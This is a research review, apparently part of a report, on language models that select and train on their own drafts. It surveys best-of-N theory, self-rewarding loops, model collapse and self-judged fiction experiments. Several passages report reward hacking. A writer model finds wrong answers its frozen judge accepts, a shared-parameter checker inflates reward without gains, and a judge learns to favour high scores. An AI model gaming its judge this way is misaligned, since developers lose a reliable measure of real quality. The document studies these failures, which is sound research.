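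Each additional draft helps less than the one before. The expected highest draw rises only from 1.77 to 3.24 when N goes from 16 to 1,000, so a developer who generates about 60 times as many drafts gets less than twice the gain. A weak judge, with a correlation of 0.5, needs about 31 drafts to match what a perfect judge gets from four. Reddy M and Karmakar give a simpler rule, that the weak judge needs N^(1/ρ²) drafts to match a perfect judge's N, but it applies only to very large N. It would give 256 here, and they warn against using it for ordinary numbers of drafts.

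The normality assumption matters most for the highest scores. In the normal model, a judge whose scores have any positive correlation with true quality keeps finding better drafts as N grows. Reddy M and Karmakar tested this on short computer programs, where running a program reveals its true quality, using a simple judge that looked only at surface features. The quality of the judge's choice peaked at about 512 drafts and had fallen to 0.10 out of 1 by 2,048, although the judge's own scores kept rising. Choosing by running the programs reached 0.83. In a large enough batch, the highest-scoring program is often one that happens to benefit from the judge's mistakes. In a larger set of programs, the quality of the judge's choice levelled off instead of falling.

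The formula can also be too pessimistic. Language models judging code had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results, yet their choices from 32 drafts achieved 74% of what a perfect judge's choices would have. They were bad at scoring the whole range but good at ranking the best programs near the top. When Reddy M and Karmakar replaced the ordinary correlation with a rank-based one, their predictions for these judges had a median error of about 4%. A developer testing whether best-of-N will work on scripts should therefore check the judge's top choices with readers, because its average agreement with them may be misleading.

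The gain also shrinks if the developer repeats the process. Suppose training makes the writer produce drafts exactly like those the judge selected from batches of 16. Those drafts vary much less in the aspects of quality that the judge can detect, and as much as before in the rest. Among them, the correlation between score and quality drops from 0.5 to about 0.3. A second round of selection then raises average quality by about 0.5 standard deviations of the original drafts' quality, compared with 0.9 in the first round.

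### Making the selected drafts typical

Generating 16 drafts of every episode takes a lot of compute, so a developer may prefer to train the writer model until its first attempt resembles the drafts it previously selected. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening. The model rates its own answers with a "self-reward", and training makes the highest-rated answers more likely. The developer can train the model to imitate the best of N answers to each prompt, or use the self-reward in reinforcement learning in place of the usual reward model's score.

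Sharpening by imitation depends on the model already being able to write good answers, a condition Huang and colleagues call coverage. If a model writes an excellent story once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 has only a 1.6% chance of containing one, and an even chance takes about 700 drafts. If it never writes one, no judge can select one. Huang and colleagues prove that with enough coverage, imitating the best of N uses samples about as efficiently as any method can in the worst case. Reinforcement learning can get around the need for coverage, but only if the training deliberately explores answers that the model would rarely give. Self-training is therefore more likely to make a model's occasional successes common than to teach it a kind of comedy it has never written.

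The proofs use a simple self-reward, the logarithm of the answer's probability under the original model, so the model is in effect rating its own certainty. Huang and colleagues tested this on seven models and six tasks, generating 50 answers to each question. Choosing the most probable of these answers often beat the usual shortcut of taking the most likely token at each step. On mathematics problems, one small model's correct answers were noticeably more probable than its wrong ones, so its certainty was a useful guide to quality.

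### Whether certainty can reward novelty

Certainty is a much worse guide to fiction. There are usually many ways to get a sum wrong and one way to get it right, so it makes sense that the right answer stands out. There are many good endings to a story, and the most probable one is the ending the model would write most often anyway. With the usual penalty β for moving away from the original model, training on this self-reward leads to a writer whose probabilities are proportional to

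p₀(story)^(1 + 1/β)

This is the earlier formula for typicality bias without the quality term, so common endings become more common whether or not anyone prefers them.

A story could still be predictable to the model and new to its readers. For example, a model trained on an obscure author's complete works could predict that author's habits well, though most readers would never have encountered them. But the self-reward doesn't measure novelty to readers, and it always ranks a less probable story below a more probable one. It also favors short stories, since every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. Unless the developer divided the reward by the number of tokens, a one-word story would score higher than almost any full-length one.

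Self-judging methods usually ask the model which story is better, and these results apply only loosely to that kind of judgment. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that small models' answers depended only slightly on predictability. A model asked this question could in principle favour a novel story, but the proofs about certainty do not guarantee that it will.

### Whether a model can learn anything from itself

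A common objection to self-training is that a model can't gain new knowledge from its own output. The exact version of this in information theory is the data-processing inequality, by which no processing of a model's output can add information about the outside world that the model lacked. Huang and colleagues accept this but argue that a model may contain knowledge it fails to use when it generates text, and that selection makes this knowledge usable.

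For example, the number 8,633 completely determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so learning them adds no information in the technical sense. Most people would still find them useful to know. Similarly, a model may be able to notice that a draft's final scene contradicts its third, yet write such scenes because it can't plan that far ahead. Training the model on the drafts it found consistent could make its later drafts more consistent.

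Because sampling is random, a model can produce plots that nobody has written before, but it can't discover a change in viewers' taste by grading them. If viewers have become tired of time loops since the model's training ended, its parameters contain no record of that, and grading another million of its own episodes won't add one. Self-selection can still help with coherence, continuity and other qualities the model can already judge.

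### Guarantees for self-rewarding models

Huang and colleagues analysed a model that rates answers once and then trains. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to repeated rounds. The reward is again the logarithm of an answer's probability, but it is computed under the current model, so each round of training also changes how answers are scored.

The result for a single round depends heavily on the starting model. Fu and colleagues measure its quality by κ, the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's favourite answer. A model that gives its favourite answer half the time has a κ of 2, and a less certain model has a larger one. In the hardest cases, the chance that a round of training on n samples fails is at least roughly

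√(κ × log(number of possible models) / n)

Fu and colleagues conclude that a model can overcome a poor start by repeating the process over many rounds. The starting model's influence fades exponentially with the number of rounds, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

These results are hard to apply to fiction. If the model never gives any token a probability above 90%, its most likely 500-token story has a probability of at most 0.9⁵⁰⁰. This makes κ at least 10²², and in the hardest cases one round would need a comparable number of samples. The guarantee for many rounds also assumes that the probability of the model's most likely answer never falls below a fixed level, and that this answer always stays clearly more likely than the runner-up.

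The definition of success is a bigger problem. In this theory, a round succeeds only if the model gives its own favourite answer more than half the time. That is a sensible test for a mathematics problem, but a writer model that passed it would respond to a request for a story with the same story, word for word, more than half the time. Fu and colleagues prove that self-rewarding makes a model consistent with itself, which for a television series is close to the oatmeal problem that worried Fable.

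*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how far self-improvement can go before it stops. It compares the quality of a model's ordinary answers with that of answers the model selects from several attempts. It assumes that the gap between the two drives improvement in both, and that ordinary answers improve faster. The gap then closes exponentially, and progress stops when it has closed or nearly closed. For example, if ordinary answers start four units behind and improve twice as fast as selected ones, they will improve by eight units in total and the selected ones by four.

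A larger starting gap means more improvement, which fits the best-of-N formula. Sun and colleagues found that the exponential curves matched training on mathematics problems well, and that a limited amount of outside data helps about equally whenever the developer adds it. But their equations describe a pattern without deriving it from how networks learn, and they measure capability by the model's uncertainty about its answers. A model that had settled on a single plot would be very certain, so this measure would count the loss of variety as progress.

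### From model collapse to selection loops

Research on repeated self-training began with models that trained on all of their output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reviews this work. Shumailov and colleagues showed that the rarest kinds of output disappear and that the damage can be irreversible, an effect called model collapse. Chance alone can cause it. If 1% of a model's episodes are musicals and the developer trains the next model on 100 episodes, there is a 37% chance that none of them is a musical, which would leave the next model with no musicals to learn from. Later studies found that a loop can remain stable if every round includes enough real data, or if the developer keeps the old data and adds to it instead of replacing it.

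People rarely keep everything a model makes, however. Midjourney, an image generator, shows four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. At least one public dataset contains only the enlarged pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when each new model trains on such choices. They assume that the selector sees K random works and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to K options, and that training reproduces the selected works perfectly. The share of a work x in the next model's output is then

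next share of x = current share of x × K × P(x wins against K − 1 random rivals)

A work with an average chance of winning, 1/K, keeps the same share. Better-scoring works gain share from the others.

Suppose a model writes two kinds of episode, A and B, in equal numbers, and the selector compares two episodes at a time. Pairs of the same kind don't change the balance. When the pair is mixed, the selector picks A 60% of the time. If a is A's share, its next share is

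a² + 2a(1 − a) × 0.6

A's share of episodes rises from 50% to 55%, then to 60% and 65%. After 20 rounds it reaches 99%, although the selector still picks B in 40% of mixed pairs and no one decided to eliminate B.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that in each round the average of exp(r), where r is a work's score, rises by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r). Improvement stops only when all the remaining works have the same score. In the long run the model produces only the highest-scoring works that it could write at the start, in their original proportions. When K is very large, t rounds of selection are equivalent to ordinary preference training with a penalty weight β of 1/t. After ten rounds, β is effectively 0.1, even if the developer never intended to weaken the penalty.

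Reference data slows or stops this process. Suppose a fixed part of each round's training data, such as a library of human-written episodes, is an even mix of A and B. The table shows A's share in the same example.

| Reference data in each round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 89% | 100% |
| 10% | 62% | 75% | 79% |
| 25% | 59% | 63% | 64% |
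| 50% | 54% | 55% | 55% |

Mixing in even 10% reference data is enough to keep B from disappearing. But reference data limits improvement as well as drift. If A really is better, a developer who mixes in 50% loses most of the improvement.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) stays above its starting level in a mixed loop, and they bound how far the model can move from the reference data. The bound applies only if selected works make up less than 1/K of each round's data, where K is the number of drafts each work is selected from. With 16 drafts, that is about 6%. For pairs, the table's row with 50% reference data is on the boundary and the rows with 10% and 25% are outside it, yet all three settle. The theorem is therefore a conservative guide to how much reference data a loop needs.

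The theory was also tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. When the selector favoured aeroplanes, the generator produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the data and the selector favoured no category, the mix of categories stayed roughly even while the average score rose and then levelled off.

### When the selector is a model

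Ferbach and colleagues assume that people do the selecting, which is why their title includes the phrase "optimize human preferences". Their proof uses only a fixed score and the choice formula, so if a model makes the choices, the loop maximises the model's score instead. If readers have no preference between A and B but the judge mistakenly leans towards A, A still reaches 65% in three rounds.

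One of their own experiments comes close to this. The selector was an image classifier that favoured pictures it could classify with confidence, whatever the category. It was more confident about some categories than others, and the mix became steadily more uneven. A judge that favours clear, coherent scripts could similarly drive out slow mysteries, even with no explicit preference against them.

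A model judge may also be more consistent than a crowd of people. Readers who disagree or waver let some of the less popular works through. If a judge picked A in every mixed pair, A's share would rise from 50% to 75%, 94% and then 99.6% in three rounds. But the biases researchers have measured can be much smaller than in the example. One small judge appeared about 1.2 percentage points more likely than chance to choose the more predictable of two drafts. With selection from pairs, a bias of that size would take about 17 rounds to raise a 50% share to 60%, and about 90 rounds to raise it to 90%. Choosing from larger batches would speed this up. For a developer who trains for only a few rounds, a large bias, such as a strong preference for long stories, may therefore be a greater risk than a subtle one.

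Reference data limits how much a bad judge can distort the writer's output, but it doesn't improve the judge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes an experiment in which an attacker corrupted some of the choices that a CIFAR-10 generator trained on. Adding real photographs brought the mix of generated images closer to the real mix, but a limited amount was not enough to defend against the attack. A biased judge is a milder threat because its errors aren't chosen to do harm, but they are also consistently skewed in one direction.

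*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies loops in which a model's owner chooses what the model learns from, and the public then chooses among the results. Both have fixed tastes. If their favourites overlap, only the shared favourites survive. If they have no favourites in common, the paper finds that the owner decides which works survive and the public only picks the ones it likes best among them. In television, a judge model that filters episodes before anyone sees them could take the owner's part, and viewers who shared none of its favourites might be unable to correct its choices later.

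This last result seems to depend on how they simplify the loop. If both choices fed fully into the next round and both selectors chose from very large batches, each work's share would grow in proportion to exp(owner's score + public's score). The works with the highest combined score would then survive, whoever chose first. The owner's advantage is more obvious when the filter is strict, because the public can't choose a work that the filter has already removed.

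Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two selectors have different favourites, no loop of this kind can do all three of the following: keep the works that only one selector likes, give both selectors equal influence, and reach the same result from any starting point. A developer who wants a varied series that reflects viewers and the judge equally would have to accept that early choices have lasting effects.

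### Viewers whose tastes follow the output

Viewers' tastes can change with what they watch. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in the training loop by representing taste as weights on a work's features. After each round, the weights move a fraction of the way towards the average features of the model's new output. People who see mostly aeroplanes come to like aeroplanes a little more, choose more of them, and so see even more.

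Without reference data, any kind of work can end up as the only kind the model produces. Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in. Which kind wins depends on the starting point, so it can be decided by chance in what the model produced and viewers liked early on. In their test on CIFAR-10, users who initially liked only aeroplanes drove the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and users who initially liked only cats drove the model towards cats.

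For kinds of work with no features in common, the proof covers only cases where the winning kind already makes up more than seven-eighths of the output, and the experiment started far below that. Its users also began with a strong preference and moved only 1% of the way per round, so users with fixed tastes would probably have produced much the same result. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what strong selection does than of what changing tastes add.

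Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the loop settles at a single outcome from any starting point. In their experiment, real photographs made up 90% of each round's data, and the categories stayed close to even whether users initially preferred aeroplanes or cats. But with the experiment's settings, the theorem applies only if selected images make up no more than about one part in ten billion of the data, and they made up 10%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's constants describe the worst case.

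The choice of reference data can matter as much as the amount. Wei and colleagues aimed to keep each of four rarer categories at 8% or more of the output. All four fell short when an even mix of real photographs made up half the data. A mix weighted toward what selection was removing met the target while making up only a third of the data. For a series, this would mean choosing human-written episodes of the kinds the judge tends to reject, not just adding more.

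Changing tastes also make ratings less useful as a warning that the series is becoming less varied. If viewers come to like what the system makes, their ratings rise anyway, and a developer who looks only at the average will think the system is succeeding.

### Several models learning from one another

Film and television producers already combine models that generate text, images and speech, and a new model may train on online content generated by other companies' models. Zhang and colleagues studied two models that train partly on each other's output. Both models still stabilize if every training round includes enough real data, but more human selection no longer guarantees a better result, even for the model that receives it.

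The reversal can come from a side effect. Suppose viewers' choices make one model's scripts one unit funnier and one unit harder to follow. A second model turns these scripts into scenes, and the scriptwriting model later trains on the scenes. If each unit of lost clarity removes 1.5 units of humour in this loop, the scripts end up half a unit less funny than before, even though viewers chose the funnier ones each time. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a text model and an image model, but with their numbers, repeated full retraining would overshoot further in each round and never reach the point they calculate. The reversal can also happen in a loop that settles, as it does with the numbers above.

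Their experiments give more direct support. Two image generators trained on real photographs and on selected images from themselves and each other. One model's selector preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Raising the share of selected images from 50% to 60% improved the warm model by its own standard when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. In the setting where the warm model took the most data from the cool model and had only a little influence on it, the same increase made the warm model worse. A test with two small language models, one summarising articles and one paraphrasing short texts, gave less clear results, because training on each other's material hardly changed how well each performed its own task.

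A colour formula made the "human" choices in the image experiment, and classifiers made them in the other CIFAR-10 tests. So although the theorems on changing tastes and interacting models are about people, the experiments tested automatic selectors. This makes the experiments more relevant to a developer whose model judges its own output, but gives less reason to be reassured by the word "human".

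### When the judge is retrained with the writer

A developer may try to prevent over-optimisation by retraining the reward model on the writer's latest work, with new ratings from people, so that it learns about the kinds of story the writer now produces. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that this can still fail, because the writer's output determines which stories the reward model learns from.

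They treat the process as a game in which the writer moves first and the judge responds by fitting the ratings. Ordinary training changes the writer as if the judge would stay the same. The full effect of a change in the writer has a second part, which comes from how the new stories alter the judge. Gauthier and colleagues call it parameter steering. In a simplified version, the missing term for a story is

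−(r − U) × (size of the judge's response)²

Here r is the judge's score, U is the true quality, and the judge's response is how much its score for that story changes when its parameters change. If the judge overrates a story, r − U is positive and the term is a penalty. A writer trained with this term would avoid overrated stories before retraining had corrected the judge's scores. Without the term, the writer shifts towards producing overrated stories, and retraining may correct the judge too slowly or not at all. Gauthier and colleagues call this result alignment collapse.

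Nobody knows the true quality of a story, so the paper also proposes an estimate that doesn't need it. If a story's score fell after the judge was last retrained, the judge had probably been overrating the story, and the writer should get less credit, or more if the score rose.

In small simulations with a known best answer, the standard method first approached that answer and then drifted away, while the corrected method reached it. Collapse was most likely when the judge was too simple to represent true quality, and a larger judge often helped the standard method considerably. This seems important for fiction, because it is hard to imagine a judge that can represent everything viewers care about.

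Gauthier and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, for 500 rounds. In each round, it wrote eight answers and learned from the one with the highest score. A frozen copy of the same model stood in for human raters. Another model compared the results on 817 questions designed to test truthfulness. Leaving out ties, it preferred the version with the full correction to the standard one 63% of the time. It preferred the version with the estimate to the standard one 55% of the time, but nearly half of those comparisons were ties. The evidence for the version with the estimate, which is the practical one, is therefore weak, and it comes from factual questions.

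The correction needs ratings from someone outside the loop. If the judge rates the new stories itself and then trains on its own scores, r − U is zero for every story, so it has no error to learn from. Training on its own verdicts can be worse, because it can make the judge more confident without any new evidence. For example, if the judge gives story A a 60% chance of being better than story B, records A as the winner and trains on that record, the Bradley–Terry formula pushes its estimate above 60%.

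The effect is strongest when the reward is the model's own certainty, as in the theory of Fu and colleagues. For example, suppose one ending starts out twice as common as another and β is 1. If the original model remains the judge and each round penalizes movement from the previous writer, the common ending becomes 4, 8 and then 16 times as common as the other over three rounds of training. If the judge is always the latest version of the writer, the ratios are 4, 16 and 256.

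## Experiments in which a model is trained on its own verdicts

Several research teams have trained models on their own verdicts, most of them using chat answers, mathematics or medical questions. One team trained models to write short stories and then asked people to read the stories.

### Self-rewarding language models

Much of this work follows the approach that Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, to respond to requests by using 3,200 human-written answers as examples. To teach it to judge, they had an early version of the model score other answers, which people had already ranked, out of 5 and explain each score. They then trained the model on 1,630 of these evaluations whose scores matched the human ranking.

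A separate, fixed model then wrote new requests. For each request, the model in training wrote four answers and scored each one three times. The researchers averaged the scores and paired the best answer with the worst, skipping requests where the two tied. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO, and the new version answered and scored the next batch. Yuan and colleagues count three rounds, but the first used only human data, so the model trained on its own verdicts in two of them.

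GPT-4 preferred answers from round two to those from round one in 55.5% of cases and the reverse in 11.7%, with the rest tied. It preferred round three to round two by 47.7% to 12.5%. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and reached similar conclusions. But the average length of an answer rose from 1,092 to 2,552 over the three rounds. Longer answers tend to get better ratings, so length may explain some of the improvement.

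The training also relied partly on an outside model. Every 200 steps, Claude 2, made by another company, compared the newest answers with the previous ones, and the researchers used its verdicts to decide when to stop.

The model's judging improved much less than its writing. Before it had any examples of judging, it agreed with people's rankings of pairs of answers 65.1% of the time. Training on the human-ranked examples raised this to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-training raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. People's rankings account for nearly 14 points of the gain and self-training for 3. The test seems to contain about 500 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of almost 2 points and the 3-point gain could be partly chance.

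The judging prompt would need rewriting for fiction, because it awards the fourth of its five points to an answer "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". That criterion makes sense for travel advice but not for a character's monologue. The wording of such prompts matters a great deal, since the same early model agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs when given a different five-point prompt.

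### Why a judge can stand still while the writer improves

The preference pairs in this loop contained answers but no judgments, so training on them directly rewards better answers, and any change in judging is a side effect. Yuan and colleagues measured a small gain in judging, so *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) slightly overstates the case when it concludes that the model's ability to judge does not change. However, the loop has no mechanism for correcting a bad verdict.

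A judge that doesn't change becomes less useful as the writer improves. If most drafts once deserved a 2 or a 3 and now deserve a 4 or a 5, a five-point scale leaves little room to separate good drafts from excellent ones. Garg and colleagues found that small models often gave both answers in a pair the same score. Qwen 2.5 7B ranked only 49.8% of pairs correctly by scoring each answer, apparently because a tie counts as a mistake. When the researchers instead asked it whether each answer was suitable and compared the probabilities of "Yes", it ranked 77.7% correctly. A model may therefore be able to tell two drafts apart even when it gives them the same score out of 5, though none of the test pairs were stories.

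In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model's judging as well as its answers. The model, Llama 3 8B, wrote seven answers to each request and judged each answer 11 times. The researchers took the answer whose 11 scores varied most and had the model compare its judgments of that answer, two at a time and in both orders. They then trained the model on the best and worst judgments as a preference pair, alongside the usual pair of answers.

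They also kept the answers from getting much longer by choosing the shortest answer with a score near the top as the winner and the longest with a score near the bottom as the loser. The average answer was 1,943 characters long before the loop began and 2,003 after four rounds.

The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without judge training reached 35.5%. Judge training seems to have helped the answers, though the loop achieved most of the gain without it.

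The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last through the later rounds. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model's own answers had become too different from the human ones in the test. The model also developed a bias toward higher scores when comparing judgments. When two judgments gave an answer different scores, it chose the higher one 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. Training on those choices rewards the judge for giving high scores, whether or not the answers deserve them. The researchers trained the judge in only two of the four rounds.

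### Learning to write stories from a frozen judge

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) applied self-judging to fiction. They first measured the generation–verification gap to find out whether a model can pick out its own better stories. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote N stories for a prompt, compared every pair, and chose the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then compared that story with five others for the same prompt. The chosen story won more than half of these comparisons even when N was 2, and its win rate rose with N. Qwen3-8B, which is twice the size, gained more at every N.

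Motwani and colleagues treat GPT-5.2's verdicts as the correct answers, so they measured how well a small model's choices match those of a much larger one. No human readers took part at this stage.

When the model chooses between two drafts, the paper splits the gap into two parts:

gap = (average difference in quality between two drafts) × (judge's accuracy − 1/2)

Accuracy here gives more weight to pairs that differ more in quality. If two drafts typically differ by 20 points out of 100 and the judge picks the better one 60% of the time, using its choice instead of a random one improves quality by 20 × 0.1, or 2 points. Motwani and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small step of idealised training on these verdicts raises average quality in proportion to the gap. Progress stops if the drafts all become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart. If the writer starts using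 a style that the judge overrates, accuracy can fall below one half, and training then makes the stories worse.

The writer started training as Qwen3-4B, and the judge was a frozen copy of the same model. The writer produced eight stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time, and each story's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat.

For the first 100 steps of training, the judge considered only whether a story followed its prompt. Every 100 steps, the researchers added another criterion, such as plot coherence or natural dialogue, until there were 13. They added the last, originality, at step 1,200. The newest criterion carried half the weight, and the earlier ones split the other half equally.

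They chose the interval between changes of criteria after training models on single criteria for 200 steps. Performance on the chosen criterion improved steadily, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell. Changing the criteria is meant to prevent this over-optimisation by redirecting the writer model before quality falls.

Comparing stories also keeps their scores from all approaching the maximum, which can happen when a judge scores them one at a time and leaves the writer with little to learn from. Within a group, the stories' win rates always average one half, so the judge has to keep ranking some above others. Judging one criterion at a time also makes each verdict more informative. By the paper's calculation, if 13 criteria count equally and the comparisons are close, a single overall verdict carries about 1/169 as much information about any one criterion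 as a verdict on that criterion alone.

### What readers and other models preferred

In the most important evaluation, three annotators with creative writing experience compared the trained model's stories with the original model's for 500 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time overall and 61.5% of the time on coherence. Their agreement with one another was 0.55, higher than the 0.41 among the trained readers who compared human and AI excerpts, and they showed no significant preference for longer stories. With 500 prompts, the sampling error is about 2 points, which is too small to explain the improvement.

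If readers' preferences were perfectly consistent, the training improved the writing about as much as having a perfect judge choose the best of two or three drafts from the original model. The better of two drafts would beat a fresh draft from that model two-thirds of the time, and the best of three would beat it three-quarters of the time. Readers aren't that consistent, so the true gain is probably somewhat larger.

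After training, the model was still weaker than larger models in the same family. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, it won 40.0% of comparisons with the untrained Qwen3-8B and 27.9% with the untrained Qwen3-14B, up from 12.1% and 1.8% before training.

The annotators compared the trained model only with the original, so the evidence that this method beats other kinds of training comes from models acting as judges. The table shows GPT-5.2's verdicts on three benchmarks. The win rates are against the original Qwen3-4B, and the LechMazur score measures both a story's general quality and how well it uses a list of required elements.

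| Training | FictionBench win rate | Creative Writing v3 win rate | LechMazur score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77.0 |
| Separate scores, all criteria at once | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.3 |
| Separate scores, criteria added gradually | 55.7% | 61.4% | 79.6 |
| Comparisons, all criteria at once | 69.6% | 68.2% | 82.0 |
| Comparisons, criteria added gradually | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |

Most of the gain on FictionBench came from the comparisons. Adding the criteria gradually made little difference to any of the scores, and the differences are hard to distinguish from noise. Each FictionBench result is based on 40 pairs of stories. GPT-5.2 judged each pair seven times, but repeated judgments don't add stories, so the standard error is roughly 7 points.

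The better argument for changing the criteria is that the writing model kept improving for longer. Its win rate on FictionBench, averaged over five runs, reached about 75% by step 1,300, while training with separate scores on a fixed rubric levelled off early at 55% to 65%. The conference abstract of *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes baselines that "plateau or collapse" within a few hundred steps. In Ye and Benton's experiment, Qwen3-8B graded its own stories and peaked, then got worse, in a similar time.

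The order of the criteria doesn't seem to matter. Motwani and colleagues ordered theirs like a writing course, with basic skills first, but three runs with random orders did at least as well on FictionBench. On Creative Writing v3, those runs won 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1% of comparisons with the original model, a range wide enough to make any single run unreliable evidence.

Other models preferred the trained model's stories less often than GPT-5.2 did. In direct comparisons on Creative Writing v3, DeepSeek V3.2 chose them 65.4% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 59.2%. But when Claude scored the stories separately against a rubric, it gave the trained model a slightly lower score than the original, 40.0 out of 100 compared with 40.8.

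The main experiment left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. When the researchers added this safeguard, the FictionBench win rate dropped to 50.5%, erasing almost all the improvement. A weaker penalty might have kept more of the gain, but they don't report trying several penalty weights.

Larger models gained more from the method. The trained model won 54.6% of comparisons against its starting version at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. This fits the finding that the larger model was better at choosing among its own drafts. The trend is a hopeful sign for much larger models, though 14 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards.

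*Rubric Curriculum RL* is good evidence that a model can improve its fiction by using judgment it already has. It doesn't show a model acquiring better judgment, because the judge never changed. People also supplied the 13 criteria. Stories were limited to 1,024 tokens during training, so the experiment didn't test continuity across a full script or between episodes.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes creative-writing experiments in which a writer and a critic improve together. Both start as Qwen3-8B, but a much larger model, gpt-oss-120B, calculates the rewards, so any improvement in the critic depends on outside judgment.

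### When a self-trained judge has to stop

In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to judge answers but did not train a model to write them. Qwen read an answer and a rubric, explained its reasoning, and decided whether the answer met each criterion. An up-to-date copy of the same model then checked the reasoning and scored it. That score was the reward, and it used no human labels.

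The checker's answer format affected whether training made the judge more accurate. At first the checker, like the judge, answered yes or no to a list of questions. Because the two shared parameters, training that made the judge say "yes" more often had the same effect on the checker, which raised the reward. Over 90 steps, the average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while the judge's accuracy stayed at 73%. When the checker instead gave a single score from 0 to 4, the reward rose by a similar amount and accuracy improved from 72% to 79%. A developer without human labels would have seen little difference between the two reward curves.

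The better version also had to stop at some point. Liu and colleagues monitored it on 100 prompts with human-verified answers, measuring both the judge's accuracy, A, and the checker's average error, e, as a fraction of the scale. They combined these as

validity = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3

Training depends on the difference between two of the checker's scores, and both can be wrong, so the checker's error counts twice. Validity peaked near step 130 of 200.

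| Test of the judge | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria, used for monitoring | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Full set of criteria, similar prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Medical conversations | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| Correlation with people's ratings of summaries | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

A developer who tracked only the hard criteria would have continued training to step 200 and ended up with a worse judge on every other test. Of these tasks, summarization is the closest to fiction, because people rated the summaries on a continuous scale of quality, and on this task the judge scored lower at the end of training than at the start. Even at step 130, the reported figures imply that the checker's scores were off by an average of about one point out of 4.

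The limit is less strict for some models. A version with 27 billion parameters had lost little by the end of its training, and had even become slightly better at choosing between two answers. Improving the checker along with the judge also helped. When the researchers froze the checker, accuracy on the hard criteria peaked at only 62.7%.

A model can improve its own judging for a while, at least on criteria with fairly clear answers, but Liu and colleagues needed human labels to find out when to stop training. A television developer would need similar labels for scripts, and people would agree on those less often.

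*J-Zero* (2026) outlines a way to train a judge alongside a writer. It labels each pair of answers based on the roles of the two models that produced them, rather than on the judge's own scores. This stops the judge from confirming its own preferences, but it assumes that one role produces better work.

### How a writer exploits its judge

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on an arithmetic puzzle in which it had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. A frozen copy of the model judged whether its solutions were correct. With three of the four judging prompts they tried, the model over-optimised. It eventually found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its reward kept rising while its true success rate did not. With the most explicit prompt, training went about as well as it did when a program checked the answers.

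Simonds and colleagues arrived at that prompt by repeatedly revising it so that the judge would accept fewer wrong answers. They could count these errors because a program could identify which answers were wrong. No program can count the unfunny jokes a judge has accepted, so a developer working on comedy would need people to find the loopholes in the prompt.

In a later experiment, the same model invented, solved and judged its own calculus problems. It reached 43% on a competition exam, eight points above its starting level, and then stopped improving. The researchers think the frozen judge probably caused the plateau. They also found GPT-4o to be a more robust judge than the small model and less sensitive to the wording of its prompt.

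The fiction experiments contain milder examples. Under the fixed rubric in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate did not improve consistently. The trained model also repeated phrases more often than the original model, scoring 13.6 on a measure of repetition compared with 11.5. One of its stories has a string of stray symbols in the middle of the first sentence. The judge had presumably learned to ignore such flaws or had never learned to penalize them.

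The changing criteria seem to have prevented some of this. The repetition score fell to 7.5, and the randomness of the writer's word choices stayed at 93% of its original level, compared with 73% under the fixed rubric. Motwani and colleagues print two stories about a former hacker on a first date, one from the original model and one from the trained model. The original model's story uses the same passage about banned trading cards twice, almost word for word, while the trained model's has no such repetition.

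However, these measures are a poor guide to whether the stories resemble one another, because a writer can vary its wording and still reuse a plot. Both of the trained model's printed stories end with the main character drawing a lesson, one about division and the other about vulnerability, although one of the judge's 13 criteria is to avoid moralising conclusions. Two stories are too few to establish a habit, but a measure of word choice would miss this kind of similarity. For a television series, it would be more useful to compare the plots of 50 episodes and count how many end in the same way.

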